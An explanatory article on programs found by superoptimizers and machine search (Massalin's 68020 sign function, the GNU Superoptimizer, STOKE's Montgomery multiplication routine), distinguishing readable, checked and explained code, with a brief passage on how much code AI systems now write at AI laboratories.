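# Readable but unexplained code from superoptimizers and machine search

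## What it means to read a program and what it means to understand it

A superoptimizer is a program that searches for the shortest or fastest sequence of processor instructions that computes a given function. It is one kind of machine search, which is any automatic procedure that generates candidate programs and keeps the ones that score well. The candidates may come from listing every possibility, random changes, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or a language model. The first superoptimizer, from 1987, produced a four-instruction routine for finding the sign of a number. Later searches have produced sorting routines, hash functions, packing rules and methods for training neural networks.

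Many of these programs are only a few lines long, and a competent programmer can say what each line does. It can still take months or years to work out why the lines together give the right answer, or why they outperform earlier human-written code.

### Instructions, registers and flags

A processor runs a program as a list of instructions, each an elementary step such as adding two numbers. The numbers sit in registers, a small set of storage slots inside the chip. The processor also keeps flags, single bits that record facts about the last result, such as whether it was zero or whether an addition produced a carry. Most programmers write in a language such as C, which a compiler translates into instructions. Assembly code is the written form of those instructions, one to a line.

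Brumme, in *Is power of two*, gives the compiled form of a C function that tests whether a number is a power of two (1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on). It has three instructions, for the x86 processors found in most desktop computers:

1. `lea edx, [eax-1]` takes the number in the register eax, subtracts 1 and puts the answer in the register edx.
2. `test eax, edx` combines the two registers bit by bit with the AND operation, which gives 1 where both bits are 1 and 0 everywhere else. The instruction throws the combined number away and only sets flags. The zero flag becomes 1 if every bit came out as 0.
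3. `sete al` copies the zero flag into al, the lowest eight bits of eax. A 1 there means "yes, a power of two" and a 0 means "no".

That is a complete reading of the program, and it contains nothing about why subtracting 1 should have any bearing on powers of two.

### A worked example: x AND (x−1)

Writing x for the input, the program computes x AND (x−1) and checks whether the result is 0. In binary, for the inputs 12 and 8:

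| | x = 12 | x = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1100 | 1000 |
| x − 1 | 1011 | 0111 |
| x AND (x−1) | 1000 | 0000 |

So 12 becomes 8, and 8 becomes 0. In both columns the operation clears the rightmost 1-bit and leaves the other bits unchanged.

Two examples do not prove the rule, which follows from how subtraction works. Exploring Binary's *Ten Ways to Check if an Integer Is a Power Of Two* explains that subtracting 1 from a binary number that ends in zeros means borrowing from the nearest 1 to the left, much as in 1000 − 1 = 999 in decimal. That 1 becomes 0, and all the zeros after it become ones.

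The same argument works for every nonzero input x. Such an x has a lowest 1-bit at some position k, counted from 0 on the right. So x = a·2^(k+1) + 2^k, where the whole number a stands for all the bits further left. Then x − 1 = a·2^(k+1) + (2^k − 1). Above position k the two numbers agree, so AND keeps those bits. At position k, x − 1 has a 0, and below it x has only zeros, so AND gives 0 in all those positions. The result is a·2^(k+1), which is x without its lowest 1-bit.

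The test for powers of two follows from this. A power of two has exactly one 1-bit, so removing it leaves 0. Conversely, if removing the lowest 1-bit leaves 0, then a = 0 and x = 2^k.

The program wrongly returns "yes" for x = 0, because zero AND anything is zero, but 0 is not a power of two. The derivation starts from "any x other than 0", so a reader who knows it can see why the program fails there. A reader with only the three instructions would have to happen to try 0.

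### Specifications and preconditions

A specification states precisely what a program must output for every allowed input. A precondition is something that must be true of the input for a piece of code to be correct. Whether x AND (x−1) is wrong at zero depends on the specification. If the job is to remove the lowest 1-bit, and give 0 if there is none, the formula is correct for every x, including zero. If the job is to output 1 for a power of two and 0 for anything else, the three instructions that compute x AND (x−1) and test whether the result is 0 are correct only under the precondition that x is not 0.

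The precondition can also change with the meaning of the bits. Nayuki's *Some bit-twiddling functions explained* has a Java version where the condition is x > 0, since Java's ordinary integers can be negative. Excluding only zero would not be enough, because the most negative of these integers, −2,147,483,648, is stored as a 1 followed by 31 zeros. It has a single 1-bit, so it passes the bit test.

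Specialists have made this mistake. *Hacker's Delight* (Warren, 2002), which became a standard reference, contains hundreds of pages of such tricks. Its first edition described the test as determining whether an unsigned integer "is a power of 2", wording that survives in O'Reilly's *2-1. Manipulating Rightmost Bits*. That description omits zero, although the next sentence, about a related formula, explains how zero behaves. *Hacker's Delight, Second Edition* (Warren, 2012) changed the wording to "a power of 2 or is 0".

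Repairing the code raises the same difficulty. In *0 is not a power of 2*, on a forum for the D programming language, Alexandrescu (2015) posted the one-line fix `(x & (x - 1) | !x) == 0`, where `&` is AND, `|` is OR, and `!x` is 1 when x is 0 and 0 otherwise. Another participant asked whether he was sure, because the line seemed to return true for all non-zero numbers. But it returns false for 12, because the part in brackets is 8. It also returns false for 0, as it should, because that part is 1. Both programmers knew every symbol in the line, but one of them still got its behaviour wrong.

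Some broken preconditions at least make themselves known. The second-edition chapter in InformIT's *Hacker's Delight* includes a routine by R. W. Gosper that finds the next higher number with the same number of 1-bits. For x = 12 it goes like this:

- isolate the lowest 1-bit of x, which gives s = 4
- add it to x, which gives r = 16
- combine x and r with exclusive-or (1 where the bits differ), which gives 28
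- divide by s, giving 7, and shift right two places, giving 1
- combine that with r by OR, which gives 17, or 10001 in binary.

Seventeen is indeed the next number after 12 with two 1-bits. Warren warns against calling the routine with x = 0, because s is then 0 and the division fails. Dividing by zero normally stops a program, but the power-of-two test returns a wrong answer for 0 and the program continues, which makes the mistake harder to find.

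### Four questions to ask of a program

In this example, reading the operations was easy, while the reason and the precondition were extra knowledge that had to come from somewhere else. Four separate questions keep these things apart, and they apply to any program that comes out of a search:

1. Readable: can a competent reader say what each line does?
2. Checked: have tests, exhaustive runs or a proof shown that the whole program meets its specification, whether or not anyone can say why?
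3. Correctness explained: is there a reason, which a person can grasp, why the program meets its specification, and under which preconditions?
4. Performance explained: is there a reason why the program is faster or scores better than its rivals, and is it clear when that will hold?

An explanation of correctness is useful beyond the program it explains. Warren's chapter contains a theorem that a sequence of add, subtract, AND, OR and NOT instructions can compute a function exactly when each bit of the result depends only on input bits at the same position or further right. Clearing the lowest 1-bit meets this condition, but clearing the highest does not, because whether a 1 is the highest depends on the bits to its left. So no sequence of these five instructions, however long, can clear the highest 1-bit of every input. A superoptimizer limited to these instructions could reject many candidates,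 but the rejections alone would not show that every sequence fails.

Performance needs its own explanation because it depends on the machine as well as the program. Nayuki's plain version of the power-of-two test compares x with 1, 2, 4 and so on in a loop of up to 31 rounds. asawicki.info's *Operations on power of two numbers* explains that the bit trick is generally preferable because it takes a fixed number of steps and has no branches, while the work in a loop grows with the number of bits. Other methods may still be faster on some machines. A participant in the D thread suggested the popcnt instruction, which counts the 1-bits in a register. Checking that the count is exactly 1 also gives the right answer at zero. Its speed relative to the trick depends on whether the processor has the instruction and how quickly it runs. Warren makes a similar point about Gosper's routine, where other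 formulas can replace the division if division is slow. Two of those formulas can fail on machines that treat a shift by 32 places as a shift by none, so replacing the division for speed can add a precondition.

Searches usually score speed directly, leaving people to work out afterwards why the code is fast. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a small example. Anthropic gives each new Claude language model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic cautions that the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code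 leaves. The test measures only how fast a rewrite runs and whether it passes the checks, so explaining the speedup does not improve the result.

### Grades of checking

"Checked" can mean several things of very different strength.

The weakest common form is the sample test, in which someone picks inputs, works out the right answers and compares. The asawicki.info page lists results for the power-of-two test on the inputs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 123, 128 and 129. All are right except the one for 0. A tester who had left 0 out of this list would have found no error.

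Random inputs are unlikely to expose the error. A 32-bit register can hold 4,294,967,296 values, and only one of them, zero, breaks the test. A million random inputs have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it. By a standard rule of thumb, if n random inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is three in a million. That bound is correct but not very reassuring, because real programs do not draw their inputs at random and zero is among the most common numbers they handle.

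An exhaustive run tries every allowed input. For one 32-bit number, this takes a little over four seconds at a billion inputs a second, and it would be certain to find the fault at zero. For a 64-bit number, or two 32-bit numbers together, the same machine would need about 585 years. Exhaustive runs therefore suit small routines, or larger ones for which someone has shown that a limited set of inputs covers all the cases.

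A proof covers all inputs by argument. The derivation above, with its a and k, is a proof, and it holds for registers of any width. Equivalence checking means proving automatically that two programs give the same output on every input, so an obviously correct slow program can serve as the specification for a fast one. With Nayuki's loop as the specification, a checker would reject the bare bit test and could report an input, such as x = 0, on which the two differ. An automatic proof may run to thousands of mechanical steps that no one reads. It then shows that the program is correct without explaining why to anyone, so checking a program and explaining it are separate questions. A proof also covers only what its specification states, so a correct proof for all x > 0 doesn't protect a caller that passes 0.

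Statistical tests are for programs where no single output is right or wrong. A hash function, for instance, turns a piece of data into a number that decides where to store it. Almost any number will do for one item, but different items should rarely get the same number, so a tester runs very many items through and counts the collisions. Similarly, testers judge a new method for training neural networks by its average result over a number of training runs. Both tests give a measured rate, with some uncertainty, that may not hold for kinds of input outside the test.

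### How much code AI systems now write

These distinctions matter more now because AI systems write much of the code at the laboratories that build them. Anthropic put Claude's share of the lines merged into its production code at more than 80% in May 2026. In an amended stock-market filing, it later gave a figure of more than 90% of code contributions for September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The two numbers may not measure the same thing, because the prospectus does not define a "contribution", as Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out. It adds that the later figure comes from internal records no third party has verified. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% and put the company-wide average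 nearer 50% of merged lines at the time. At Google, the AI-generated share of new code rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026, with human developers reviewing the result, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has since said the percentage is no longer a meaningful measure and has given no newer figure, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'*. Anthropic counts code as good if it works and another engineer can understand it and build on it, and it reports that human review has become a bottleneck. One proposal for keeping people informed is to let automated research deliver only readable code. The three-instruction test for powers of two would satisfy that rule even though it gives the wrong answer for 0.

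## The first superoptimizer and its four-instruction sign function

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative number and 0 for zero. In C it takes two comparisons. Massalin's 1987 paper *Superoptimizer* gave a four-instruction version for the Motorola 68020, the processor in Sun's workstations of the time. A program found it by trying every possible sequence of instructions. Sun's C compiler used nine instructions for the same function, and Massalin estimated that most programmers writing assembly by hand would need eight, and clever ones six.

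### Trying every program in order of length

The user gives the superoptimizer a working machine-language program as the specification and chooses a subset of the processor's instructions. The search generates every one-instruction program from that subset, then every two-instruction program, and so on, until it finds one that behaves like the original. Because it has already tried all shorter programs, this match is as short as those instructions allow.

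The hard part is deciding whether two programs behave alike. Massalin's first version proved this by expressing each program's output as Boolean formulas (AND, OR and NOT applied to the input bits) in a standard form that lists every combination of input bits giving a 1. If the lists for two programs match, the programs are equivalent. For an addition, though, the list can have around 2^31 entries. Even with memory-saving methods, this version checked only about 40 programs a second and could not search programs longer than three instructions in reasonable time.

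The second version ran each candidate on a few inputs and compared the answers with the original program's. For the sign function, the first three inputs were −1000, 0 and 456. Together they eliminated programs that always gave the same answer, always gave answers of the same sign, or returned their input unchanged. Programs that passed then had to give the right answer for every whole number from −1024 to 1024. The rate rose to 50,000 programs a second.

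Pruning saves further time. Copying one register to another twice has the same effect as copying it once, so no shortest program contains that pair. The superoptimizer checks each sequence against a table of such wasteful combinations and skips any sequence that contains one. A person can fill in the table, or the old Boolean checker can work out the entries.

By pruning the search and using a small subset of instructions, Massalin's program found sequences of 12 instructions in several hours on a 16 MHz machine. At 50,000 programs a second, it could test 900 million programs in five hours. Ten possible instructions at each position, counting every choice of registers separately, would give a trillion 12-instruction programs, which would take about 231 days to test. The search can therefore have had only about six choices per position left after pruning. Each additional instruction multiplies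 the work, and Massalin concluded that the method was of limited use inside a compiler. Torek (1988) pointed out the same limit in *ASPLOS*, a post that reprinted the routines on the Usenet group comp.arch.

### The four instructions

A 32-bit register stores a negative number −n as 2^32 − n. The top bit is therefore 1 for every negative number and 0 for all others. If a result is too big for 32 bits, only its lowest 32 bits are kept.

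Two flags matter here. According to Motorola's *M68000 Family Programmer's Reference Manual*, the carry flag C becomes 1 when an addition carries out of the top bit, or when a subtraction has to borrow because it takes away more than is there. Arithmetic instructions also copy C into a second flag, X, the extend flag. Instructions with names such as `subx` and `addx` read X as an extra input. (Massalin's comments call it "Carry".)

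With x in register d0, the program is:

1. `add.l d0,d0` doubles x. The top bit of x moves into X, so X is 1 exactly when x is negative.
2. `subx.l d1,d1` subtracts d1 from itself and then subtracts X. Whatever d1 held before, it now holds −1 if x is negative and 0 otherwise.
3. `negx.l d0` replaces d0 with 0 − d0 − X. The flag X becomes 1 if this subtraction borrows.
4. `addx.l d1,d1` doubles d1 and adds X. The answer is in d1.

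For a negative, a zero and a positive input the registers go as follows:

| After step | x = −5 | x = 0 | x = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d0 = −10, X = 1 | d0 = 0, X = 0 | d0 = 14, X = 0 |
| 2 | d1 = −1, X = 1 | d1 = 0, X = 0 | d1 = 0, X = 0 |
| 3 | d0 = 9, X = 1 | d0 = 0, X = 0 | d0 = −14, X = 1 |
| 4 | d1 = −1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = 1 |

The third instruction also puts a number in d0 (9 in the first column), but nothing uses that number. Only the instruction's effect on the flag matters, though a reader might expect an instruction called "negate" to be there for the negated number.

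### The input that the published explanation misses

According to Massalin, the third step, `negx`, sets the carry flag if and only if d0 was nonzero. This explanation works for every input in the table and every other input except −2^31, which is a 1 followed by 31 zeros in binary. Doubling it pushes the only 1 out of the register and leaves d0 = 0. If "d0" means the register's value when `negx` reads it, the explanation implies no carry, and the final answer would be 2 × (−1) + 0 = −2. If "d0" means the original x, the statement is true, but the explanation doesn't show why it holds for this input.

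The instruction definitions show that the sequence gives the right answer for x = −2^31. Step 1 leaves d0 = 0 and X = 1. Motorola defines SUBX as destination minus source minus X, with X then taking the value of the carry flag, so step 2 computes d1 − d1 − 1 = −1, which needs a borrow and leaves X at 1. The reference page *NEGX* gives the operation in step 3 as 0 − destination − X, which here is 0 − 0 − 1. This also needs a borrow, even though d0 is zero, and *NEGate with eXtend* (1999) lists a borrow as the condition for setting both X and the carry flag. X is therefore still 1 at step 4, where d1 becomes −2 + 1 = −1.

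The same reasoning covers all inputs. After step 1, d0 and X together hold the 32 bits of x followed by a 0, for a total of 33 bits. Step 2 leaves X unchanged. Step 3 subtracts both d0 and X from zero, so it borrows unless all 33 bits are 0, which happens only when x = 0. If s is the top bit of x, then d1 is −s after step 2. The final result is 0 when x = 0 and −2s + 1 for any other x, which gives −1 when s = 1 and 1 when s = 0.

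A small change to the program shows why the missing reason matters. Replace `negx.l d0` with the ordinary negate instruction `neg.l d0`, which computes 0 − d0 and ignores the old X. This borrows exactly when d0 is nonzero, which is just what the published explanation asks for. For x = −2^31 the two versions differ:

| After step | With `negx` | With `neg` |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | d0 = 0, X = 1 | d0 = 0, X = 1 |
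| 2 | d1 = −1, X = 1 | d1 = −1, X = 1 |
| 3 | d0 = −1, X = 1 | d0 = 0, X = 0 |
| 4 | d1 = −1 | d1 = −2 |

The `neg` version is correct on every other input. It is as long as the program Massalin published, and it would have passed every test she reports for the sign function. She doesn't list which instructions were in the table for that run, though `neg` appears in other programs in the paper. If the search had reached the `neg` version first, it would have printed it and stopped.

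Massalin dropped the Boolean check because programs that passed the tests very rarely failed it, and because the formulas for most interesting programs were too large for memory. She inspected the output by hand instead, which was feasible for programs of 4 to 13 instructions, and had yet to find an incorrect one. Cox (2008) likewise writes in *Superoptimizer* that sequences that pass are usually right and that a person can check them analytically. But a person who checked the `neg` version against the printed explanation would have accepted it.

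Running the finished program on every input would have been possible even in 1987. A machine that rejects 50,000 candidates a second, most of them on the first or second input, could run one short program on all 2^32 inputs in about a day. Including −2^31 in the test list would have added almost no running time. Later searches used an automatic solver for the final check.

A similar slip turns up in an account of the version for Intel's 8086, which needs only three instructions:

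- `cwd` fills dx with copies of the top bit of ax, giving −1 or 0
- `neg ax` negates the number and sets the carry flag
- `adc dx,dx` doubles dx and adds the carry.

The blog post *Code Gems* (2009) presents the 32-bit form of this routine. The code is correct, but its comment wrongly says that the carry is set if x > 0. According to the *x86 Instruction Set Reference*, `neg` sets the carry for any nonzero operand. If it set the carry only for positive x, an input of −5 would give −2. This version handles the most negative number correctly because it negates x itself rather than 2x.

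### What people learned from the output

The sign function arrived without an explanation, and people supplied one. Massalin's most instructive example of this is a converter for decimal digits. Some machines store a decimal number with each digit in four bits of its own, so 47 becomes 0100 0111. Read as ordinary binary, that byte is 71. The obvious way to convert it is to isolate the first digit, multiply it by 10 and add the second, and that is the function Massalin gave the superoptimizer. The program that came back contains no multiplication by 10:

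| Instruction | Effect | For 47 |
|---|---|---|
| `move.b d0,d1` | copy the byte | d1 = 71 |
| `and.b #$F0,d1` | keep the first digit's four bits | d1 = 64 |
| `lsr.b #3,d1` | shift right three places, dividing by 8 | d1 = 8 |
| `sub.b d1,d0`, three times | subtract d1 from the byte three times | d0 = 63, 55, 47 |

Massalin worked out why the program works. If the digits are H and L, the stored byte has the value 16H + L. The `and` leaves 16H, and the shift turns it into 2H. Subtracting that three times removes 6H, leaving 10H + L, the number the digits represent.

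Encouraged by this, she had the superoptimizer build up to eight digits in three stages, 18 instructions in total. Each stage corrects the weight of the upper part. The first turned out to be the two-digit program again, now working on four pairs of digits at once in one 32-bit register. The second reduces a weight of 256 to 100 by subtracting 128 times and 32 times the value and adding back 4 times the value (256 − 128 − 32 + 4 = 100). The third reduces a weight of 65,536 to 10,000 by multiplying the upper half of the number by 55,536 and subtracting the result. The constant 55,536 looks arbitrary to anyone who doesn't know the idea from the two-digit case.

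Some fragments kept reappearing in different programs. One is the opening of the sign function, doubling a number and then subtracting a register from itself with the flag. It produces −1 (all ones in binary) for a negative number and 0 (all zeros) otherwise. A value like that serves as a mask. In Massalin's absolute-value program, exclusive-or with the mask followed by subtracting the mask leaves x alone when the mask is 0 and turns it into −x when the mask is all ones. (For x = −2^31 the result is again −2^31, because 2^31 doesn't fit in a signed 32-bit register.)

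Another fragment finds the smaller of X and Y. It computes X − Y, ANDs the result with a mask that is all ones if the subtraction borrowed and all zeros otherwise, and adds Y. When X is 3 and Y is 10, these steps give −7, −7 and 3. When X is 10 and Y is 3, they give 7, 0 and 3.

Massalin wrote that one of her most interesting results was a better understanding of how arithmetic and logical instructions interact, rather than the programs themselves. She planned to compile a list of such idioms. She also wrote code by hand, designing the overall structure herself and using the superoptimizer for small pieces. With the help of a second optimizing program, she wrote the C library's printing function in 500 bytes.

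The doubling idiom is still in use. In *Fold signum(x) into scmp(x, 0)*, a discussion among LLVM compiler developers, AZero13 (2025) gives a hand-written x86 sign function that starts with the same doubling and the same subtraction of a register from itself. It separately records whether the doubled number is nonzero, then uses OR to combine that result with the mask from the subtraction. At −2^31 the doubled number is 0, as on the 68020, but the mask is already −1 and OR with 0 doesn't change it. AZero13 did not know whether the compiler could be made to produce this code.

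### The four questions for the sign function

1. Readable: yes, for a reader who knows how each instruction treats the flags. `subx.l d1,d1` looks like a way of writing zero to anyone who overlooks X.
2. Checked: in 1987, on 2,049 inputs and by hand. The 33-bit argument proves it for all 2^32.
3. Correctness explained: yes, with no precondition on x or on the starting value of d1. The program overwrites d0, so a caller that still needs x has to keep a copy.
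4. Performance explained: only in part.

Massalin argued that the program could be faster because it has no conditional jumps, instructions that send execution to a different place in the program depending on a flag. A pipelined processor starts on later instructions before it has finished earlier ones, and a conditional jump can leave it without the right instructions to start on. She expected significant speedups on some pipelined machines but reported no timings. Her absolute-value program has five instructions, while the classical version with a jump has three, and she said only that hers might be faster.

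Hyde (1997), on the newsgroup comp.compilers, objected that the shortest program is not always the fastest, and that a search limited to a few instructions, with conditional jumps left out, cannot establish the optimum. Both points are fair, and Massalin claimed a guarantee only for length. Hyde also wrote that he had matched the sign function by hand in about 18 hours. He put the original search at 40 hours, a figure that does not appear in Massalin's paper. The length is less remarkable than it seemed in 1987, since O'Reilly's *2-7. Sign Function*, an extract from Warren's *Hacker's Delight*, gives a formula that takes four instructions on most machines.

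### The GNU Superoptimizer

Five years after Massalin's paper, Granlund and Kenner explained the speed more fully in *Eliminating Branches using a Superoptimizer and the GNU C Compiler*. They targeted the IBM RS/6000, on which a conditional jump could take up to three cycles if it came too soon after the comparison. The official way to avoid the jump was to compare, copy the resulting flags into a register and extract the right bit, which took six or seven cycles. IBM researchers recommended against using this method in GCC, the GNU project's C compiler.

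Granlund and Kenner wrote the GNU Superoptimizer to look for better code. Massalin's program had to run its candidates on the processor they were written for, but the GNU Superoptimizer simulates instructions in C, so it can run on one machine and search for code for another. It never generates an instruction that reads a register or carry flag before anything has been written to it, which leaves less to prune afterwards. It first tests candidates on random inputs, then gives those that pass a longer test with typical and random values.

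The search found sequences of at most three instructions and three cycles for all 16 comparisons Granlund and Kenner wanted. After talking with some of the RS/6000's architects, they had believed that no such sequence existed for many of these comparisons. The sign function the search found for the RS/6000 takes three instructions and also begins by doubling x.

Some results were counterintuitive. On the RS/6000, the C statement `if (b <= c) a++;`, for unsigned numbers, takes two instructions, one fewer than working out whether b ≤ c and storing the answer. The first subtracts b from c, which the RS/6000 does by adding the inverted bits of b and then 1, so the carry is 1 exactly when b ≤ c. The second adds the carry to a. Storing the answer takes an extra instruction because no single instruction copies the carry into a register. On the 68020 and Intel's processors, a carry flag of 1 after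 a subtraction instead signals a borrow. Granlund and Kenner report that this difference surprised a proficient assembly programmer who had written compilers for both Intel's 386 and the RS/6000.

They added the sequences to GCC by hand, as patterns that the compiler matches against the code it is translating. When several sequences did the same job, they preferred those that needed fewer spare registers. Programmers then used the sequences without seeing them, much as they later did with AlphaDev's sorting routines in the C++ library.

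The new program used a much wider choice of instructions than Massalin's, with between 100 and 1,000 possibilities at each position. Even with 100, there are ten billion possible five-instruction programs. According to GNU's documentation, the practical limit is about five instructions, and the longest sequence the program ever produced, seven instructions for the 68020, took several weeks. The search tries only five constants to keep the number of choices down. Its results are the shortest only among the instructions searched, and Massalin's results had the same weakness. Her best program for multiplying by 625 has seven instructions. Granlund and Kenner pointed out that the 68020's `lea` instruction, intended for computing memory addresses, can multiply by 5. Since 625 is 5 × 5 × 5 × 5, four of these and two copies between registers can multiply by 625 in six instructions.

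The speed of the RS/6000 sequences also depended on that machine. While Granlund and Kenner were writing, they learned that the next processor in the line would drop three of the instructions their code used and emulate them slowly in software. A new search without those instructions showed that the four signed comparisons (<, ≤, > and ≥) would each need a fourth instruction.

Neither Massalin's superoptimizer nor Granlund and Kenner's tests its output exhaustively, and neither had been known to produce a wrong sequence. Granlund and Kenner still told users to check every sequence by hand, and GNU's documentation gives the same warning.

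## A multiplication routine found by random search and proved by a solver

Massalin's superoptimizer tried every short program in order and relied on tests and a person's inspection to catch errors. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a program that makes random edits to machine code. An automatic solver must then prove that the best candidates match the original. Unlike exhaustive search, random search doesn't guarantee the shortest program, but it can find much longer ones. The main example is an 11-instruction multiplication routine for OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

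### Random edits and a cost

STOKE works on x86 code without loops. It starts from the unoptimized output of LLVM, a compiler framework for C, C++, Rust and other languages. A candidate program has 50 slots, some of which can be empty, and STOKE changes it with four kinds of edit:

- replace an instruction's operation with another that takes the same kind of operands
- replace one operand, such as a register (half of all edits)
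- swap two instructions
- replace a whole instruction with a random one, or empty its slot.

STOKE gives each candidate a two-part score, where lower is better. For the first part, it runs the candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the original's. If the right answer is 1100 and the candidate gives 1010, that adds 2. Crashes and reads from undefined registers also add to the score. The second part estimates running time by adding up the average time each instruction takes.

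An edit that lowers the cost always stays. An edit that raises it by d stays with probability e^(−0.1d), which is 37% for a rise of 10 and about 5% for a rise of 30. Accepting some bad edits lets the search back out of dead ends. (One formula in the paper uses the ratio of the two costs, but the others imply the difference, as here.)

The number of wrong bits can guide the search toward a correct program, which a yes-or-no proof can't do. Proofs are also slower, as the solver completed fewer than 100 a second, compared with nearly 500,000 test runs. STOKE therefore calls the solver only when a candidate has no wrong bits on any test. If the solver finds an input on which the candidate and the original program differ, STOKE adds that input to the tests.

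An early version of STOKE started only from the compiler's code. Its output usually matched the quality of gcc's code at the highest optimization setting (`-O3`), but rarely that of expert assembly. Small edits could not turn one algorithm into another without passing through many worse programs. STOKE now also starts from random instructions and ignores speed until it has a correct program. In this phase, a right answer in the wrong register receives only a small penalty.

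The search fails when a useless program is nearly right on every test. Rounding up to the next power of two always gives a number with a single 1-bit, so a program that returns 0 for everything has only one wrong bit per test. STOKE could not build this function, or Gosper's routine for the next number with the same number of 1-bits, from random code. It also failed at sorting.

### Eleven instructions in place of 27

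Encryption methods such as RSA multiply numbers hundreds of digits long, which a library handles in 64-bit pieces. Montgomery multiplication does this while avoiding slow divisions. Its kernel, a small routine that runs very often, computes n × m + c0 + c1 from four 64-bit numbers and returns a 128-bit result. OpenSSL's version takes m as two 32-bit halves, h (high) and l (low).

The code from gcc `-O3` has 27 instructions. It splits the multiplication into four smaller ones and adds the results. STOKE's version has 11 instructions, including a single multiplication. Schkufza and colleagues measured it at 1.6 times the speed of gcc's code and slightly faster than the handwritten assembly in OpenSSL.

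At the start, h is in ecx, l in edx, n in rsi, c0 in rdi and c1 in r8. A name such as ecx refers to the lower 32 bits of the 64-bit register rcx. When an instruction names two registers, the result goes into the second.

| | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `shlq 32, rcx` | move h to the upper half of rcx, with zeros below |
| 2 | `mov edx, edx` | clear the upper half of rdx, leaving l |
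| 3 | `xorq rdx, rcx` | combine them, so rcx holds m |
| 4 | `movq rcx, rax` | copy m to rax, where `mulq` needs it |
| 5 | `mulq rsi` | multiply by n, with the upper half of the product in rdx and the lower half in rax |
| 6 | `addq r8, rdi` | add c1 to c0 |
| 7 | `adcq 0, rdx` | add the carry to the upper half |
| 8 | `addq rdi, rax` | add c0 + c1 to the lower half |
| 9 | `adcq 0, rdx` | add the carry to the upper half |
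| 10 | `movq rdx, r8` | return the upper half |
| 11 | `movq rax, rdi` | return the lower half |

Step 2 copies a register to itself and looks like something a cleanup pass should delete. Schkufza and colleagues explain that it is necessary because it zeroes the upper 32 bits of rdx. On these processors, any write to a 32-bit register clears the upper half of the full register. The upper half of rdx may contain leftovers from earlier code, and without step 2 they would end up in m. (The upper half of rcx needs no such treatment, because the shift in step 1 pushes it out.)

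This also shows why the solver is needed. If the upper half of rdx were zero in all 32 tests, a version without step 2 would pass them all and have a lower cost because it is one instruction shorter. The solver would reject it and supply an input where those bits are not all zero.

Schkufza and colleagues say the speedup comes mainly from using a single multiplication. The additions are safe, though the paper doesn't explain why, because the largest possible result is (2^64 − 1)² + 2(2^64 − 1) = 2^128 − 1, which just fits in 128 bits. The upper half therefore never overflows, and steps 7 and 9 can't lose a carry. Similarly, the largest result with decimal digits is 9 × 9 + 9 + 9 = 99, which just fits in two digits.

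Random search does not always make code harder to follow. One test program, from Warren's *Hacker's Delight*, takes a value x and moves it on to the next in the cycle a, b, c. The book's version uses masks and exclusive-or, because some processors lack an instruction that copies a register only if two values are equal. x86 processors have one, but gcc translated the masks as written, in 15 instructions. STOKE found five:

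1. `cmpl edi, ecx` compares x with c.
2. `cmovel esi, ecx` replaces c with a if they were equal.
3. `xorl edi, esi` combines x and a by exclusive-or, which gives 0 exactly when they are equal.
4. `cmovel edx, ecx` replaces the result with b if they were equal.
5. `movq rcx, rax` returns the result.

Nothing uses the number that step 3 produces, only the zero flag. The 68020 sign function used `negx` in the same way.

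### How a solver proves that two programs agree

Equivalence checking turns a question about all inputs into a search for a single bad one. Take the rewrite of (x AND NOT y) + y to x OR y, which saves two operations. For x = 12 and y = 10:

| | Binary | Decimal |
|---|---|---|
| x | 1100 | 12 |
| y | 1010 | 10 |
| x AND NOT y | 0100 | 4 |
| (x AND NOT y) + y | 1110 | 14 |
| x OR y | 1110 | 14 |

The solver looks for an x and a y that make the last two rows differ. With 32-bit numbers there are 2^64 pairs, far too many to try one by one, so the solver treats each bit of x and y as an unknown and describes the programs as formulas over those bits. If p is a bit of x AND NOT y, and q is the bit of y in the same position, then the corresponding bit of the sum is p XOR q XOR the incoming carry, and a carry goes out if at least two of those three bits are 1. Another formula requires the two results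 to differ in at least one bit.

The solver then guesses a value for one unknown and works out what follows. When two requirements clash, it backtracks and records the clash so that it can skip every other combination that contains it. It either finds a pair of inputs on which the programs differ or rules out every possibility and reports that no counterexample exists.

A person can prove the same thing in three sentences. Wherever x AND NOT y has a 1, y has a 0, so adding them never produces a carry. The sum therefore has a 1 wherever either number does. Those are the 1s of y and the 1s of x that y lacks, which together make x OR y.

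The two proofs are equally strong for 32-bit numbers, but the person's reasoning is more general. It works for any width and shows that addition, OR and exclusive-or give the same result for any two numbers with no 1s in the same position. This explains why step 3 of the multiplication routine can use exclusive-or in place of addition, since one half of m has zeros wherever the other has 1s. The solver's answer for (x AND NOT y) + y doesn't provide this explanation.

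*Toward A More Declarative InstCombine* (Bhat, Stefanesco and colleagues, 2026) shows how to state a rule for every bit width up to 64 as a single 65-bit question for a solver. An extra variable represents the width, and masks limit the numbers to that many bits.

STOKE's formulas describe registers, flags and memory after each instruction. Multiplication is hard for solvers, so STOKE's checker treats it as an arbitrary function that gives equal outputs for equal inputs. Two programs that agree for every such function also agree for real multiplication. This shortcut can make the checker reject a correct program but not accept a wrong one.

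If the original code for the Montgomery routine multiplies in four parts, as gcc's does, then proving that one wide multiplication gives the same result requires facts about multiplication. The 2012 paper doesn't say where the checker got them. Later versions of STOKE included a small set of rules about multiplication for the solver to use.

### The four questions for the multiplication routine

1. Readable: yes, once the reader knows that `mov edx, edx` clears the upper half of rdx.
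2. Checked: Schkufza and colleagues report a solver proof that it matches the unoptimized code. An error in OpenSSL's C source would pass through unnoticed, because the source is the specification.
3. Correctness explained: yes. The paper supplies the reason for step 2, and the two halves of m and the size of the result account for the rest. The only precondition is that the inputs are in the expected registers.
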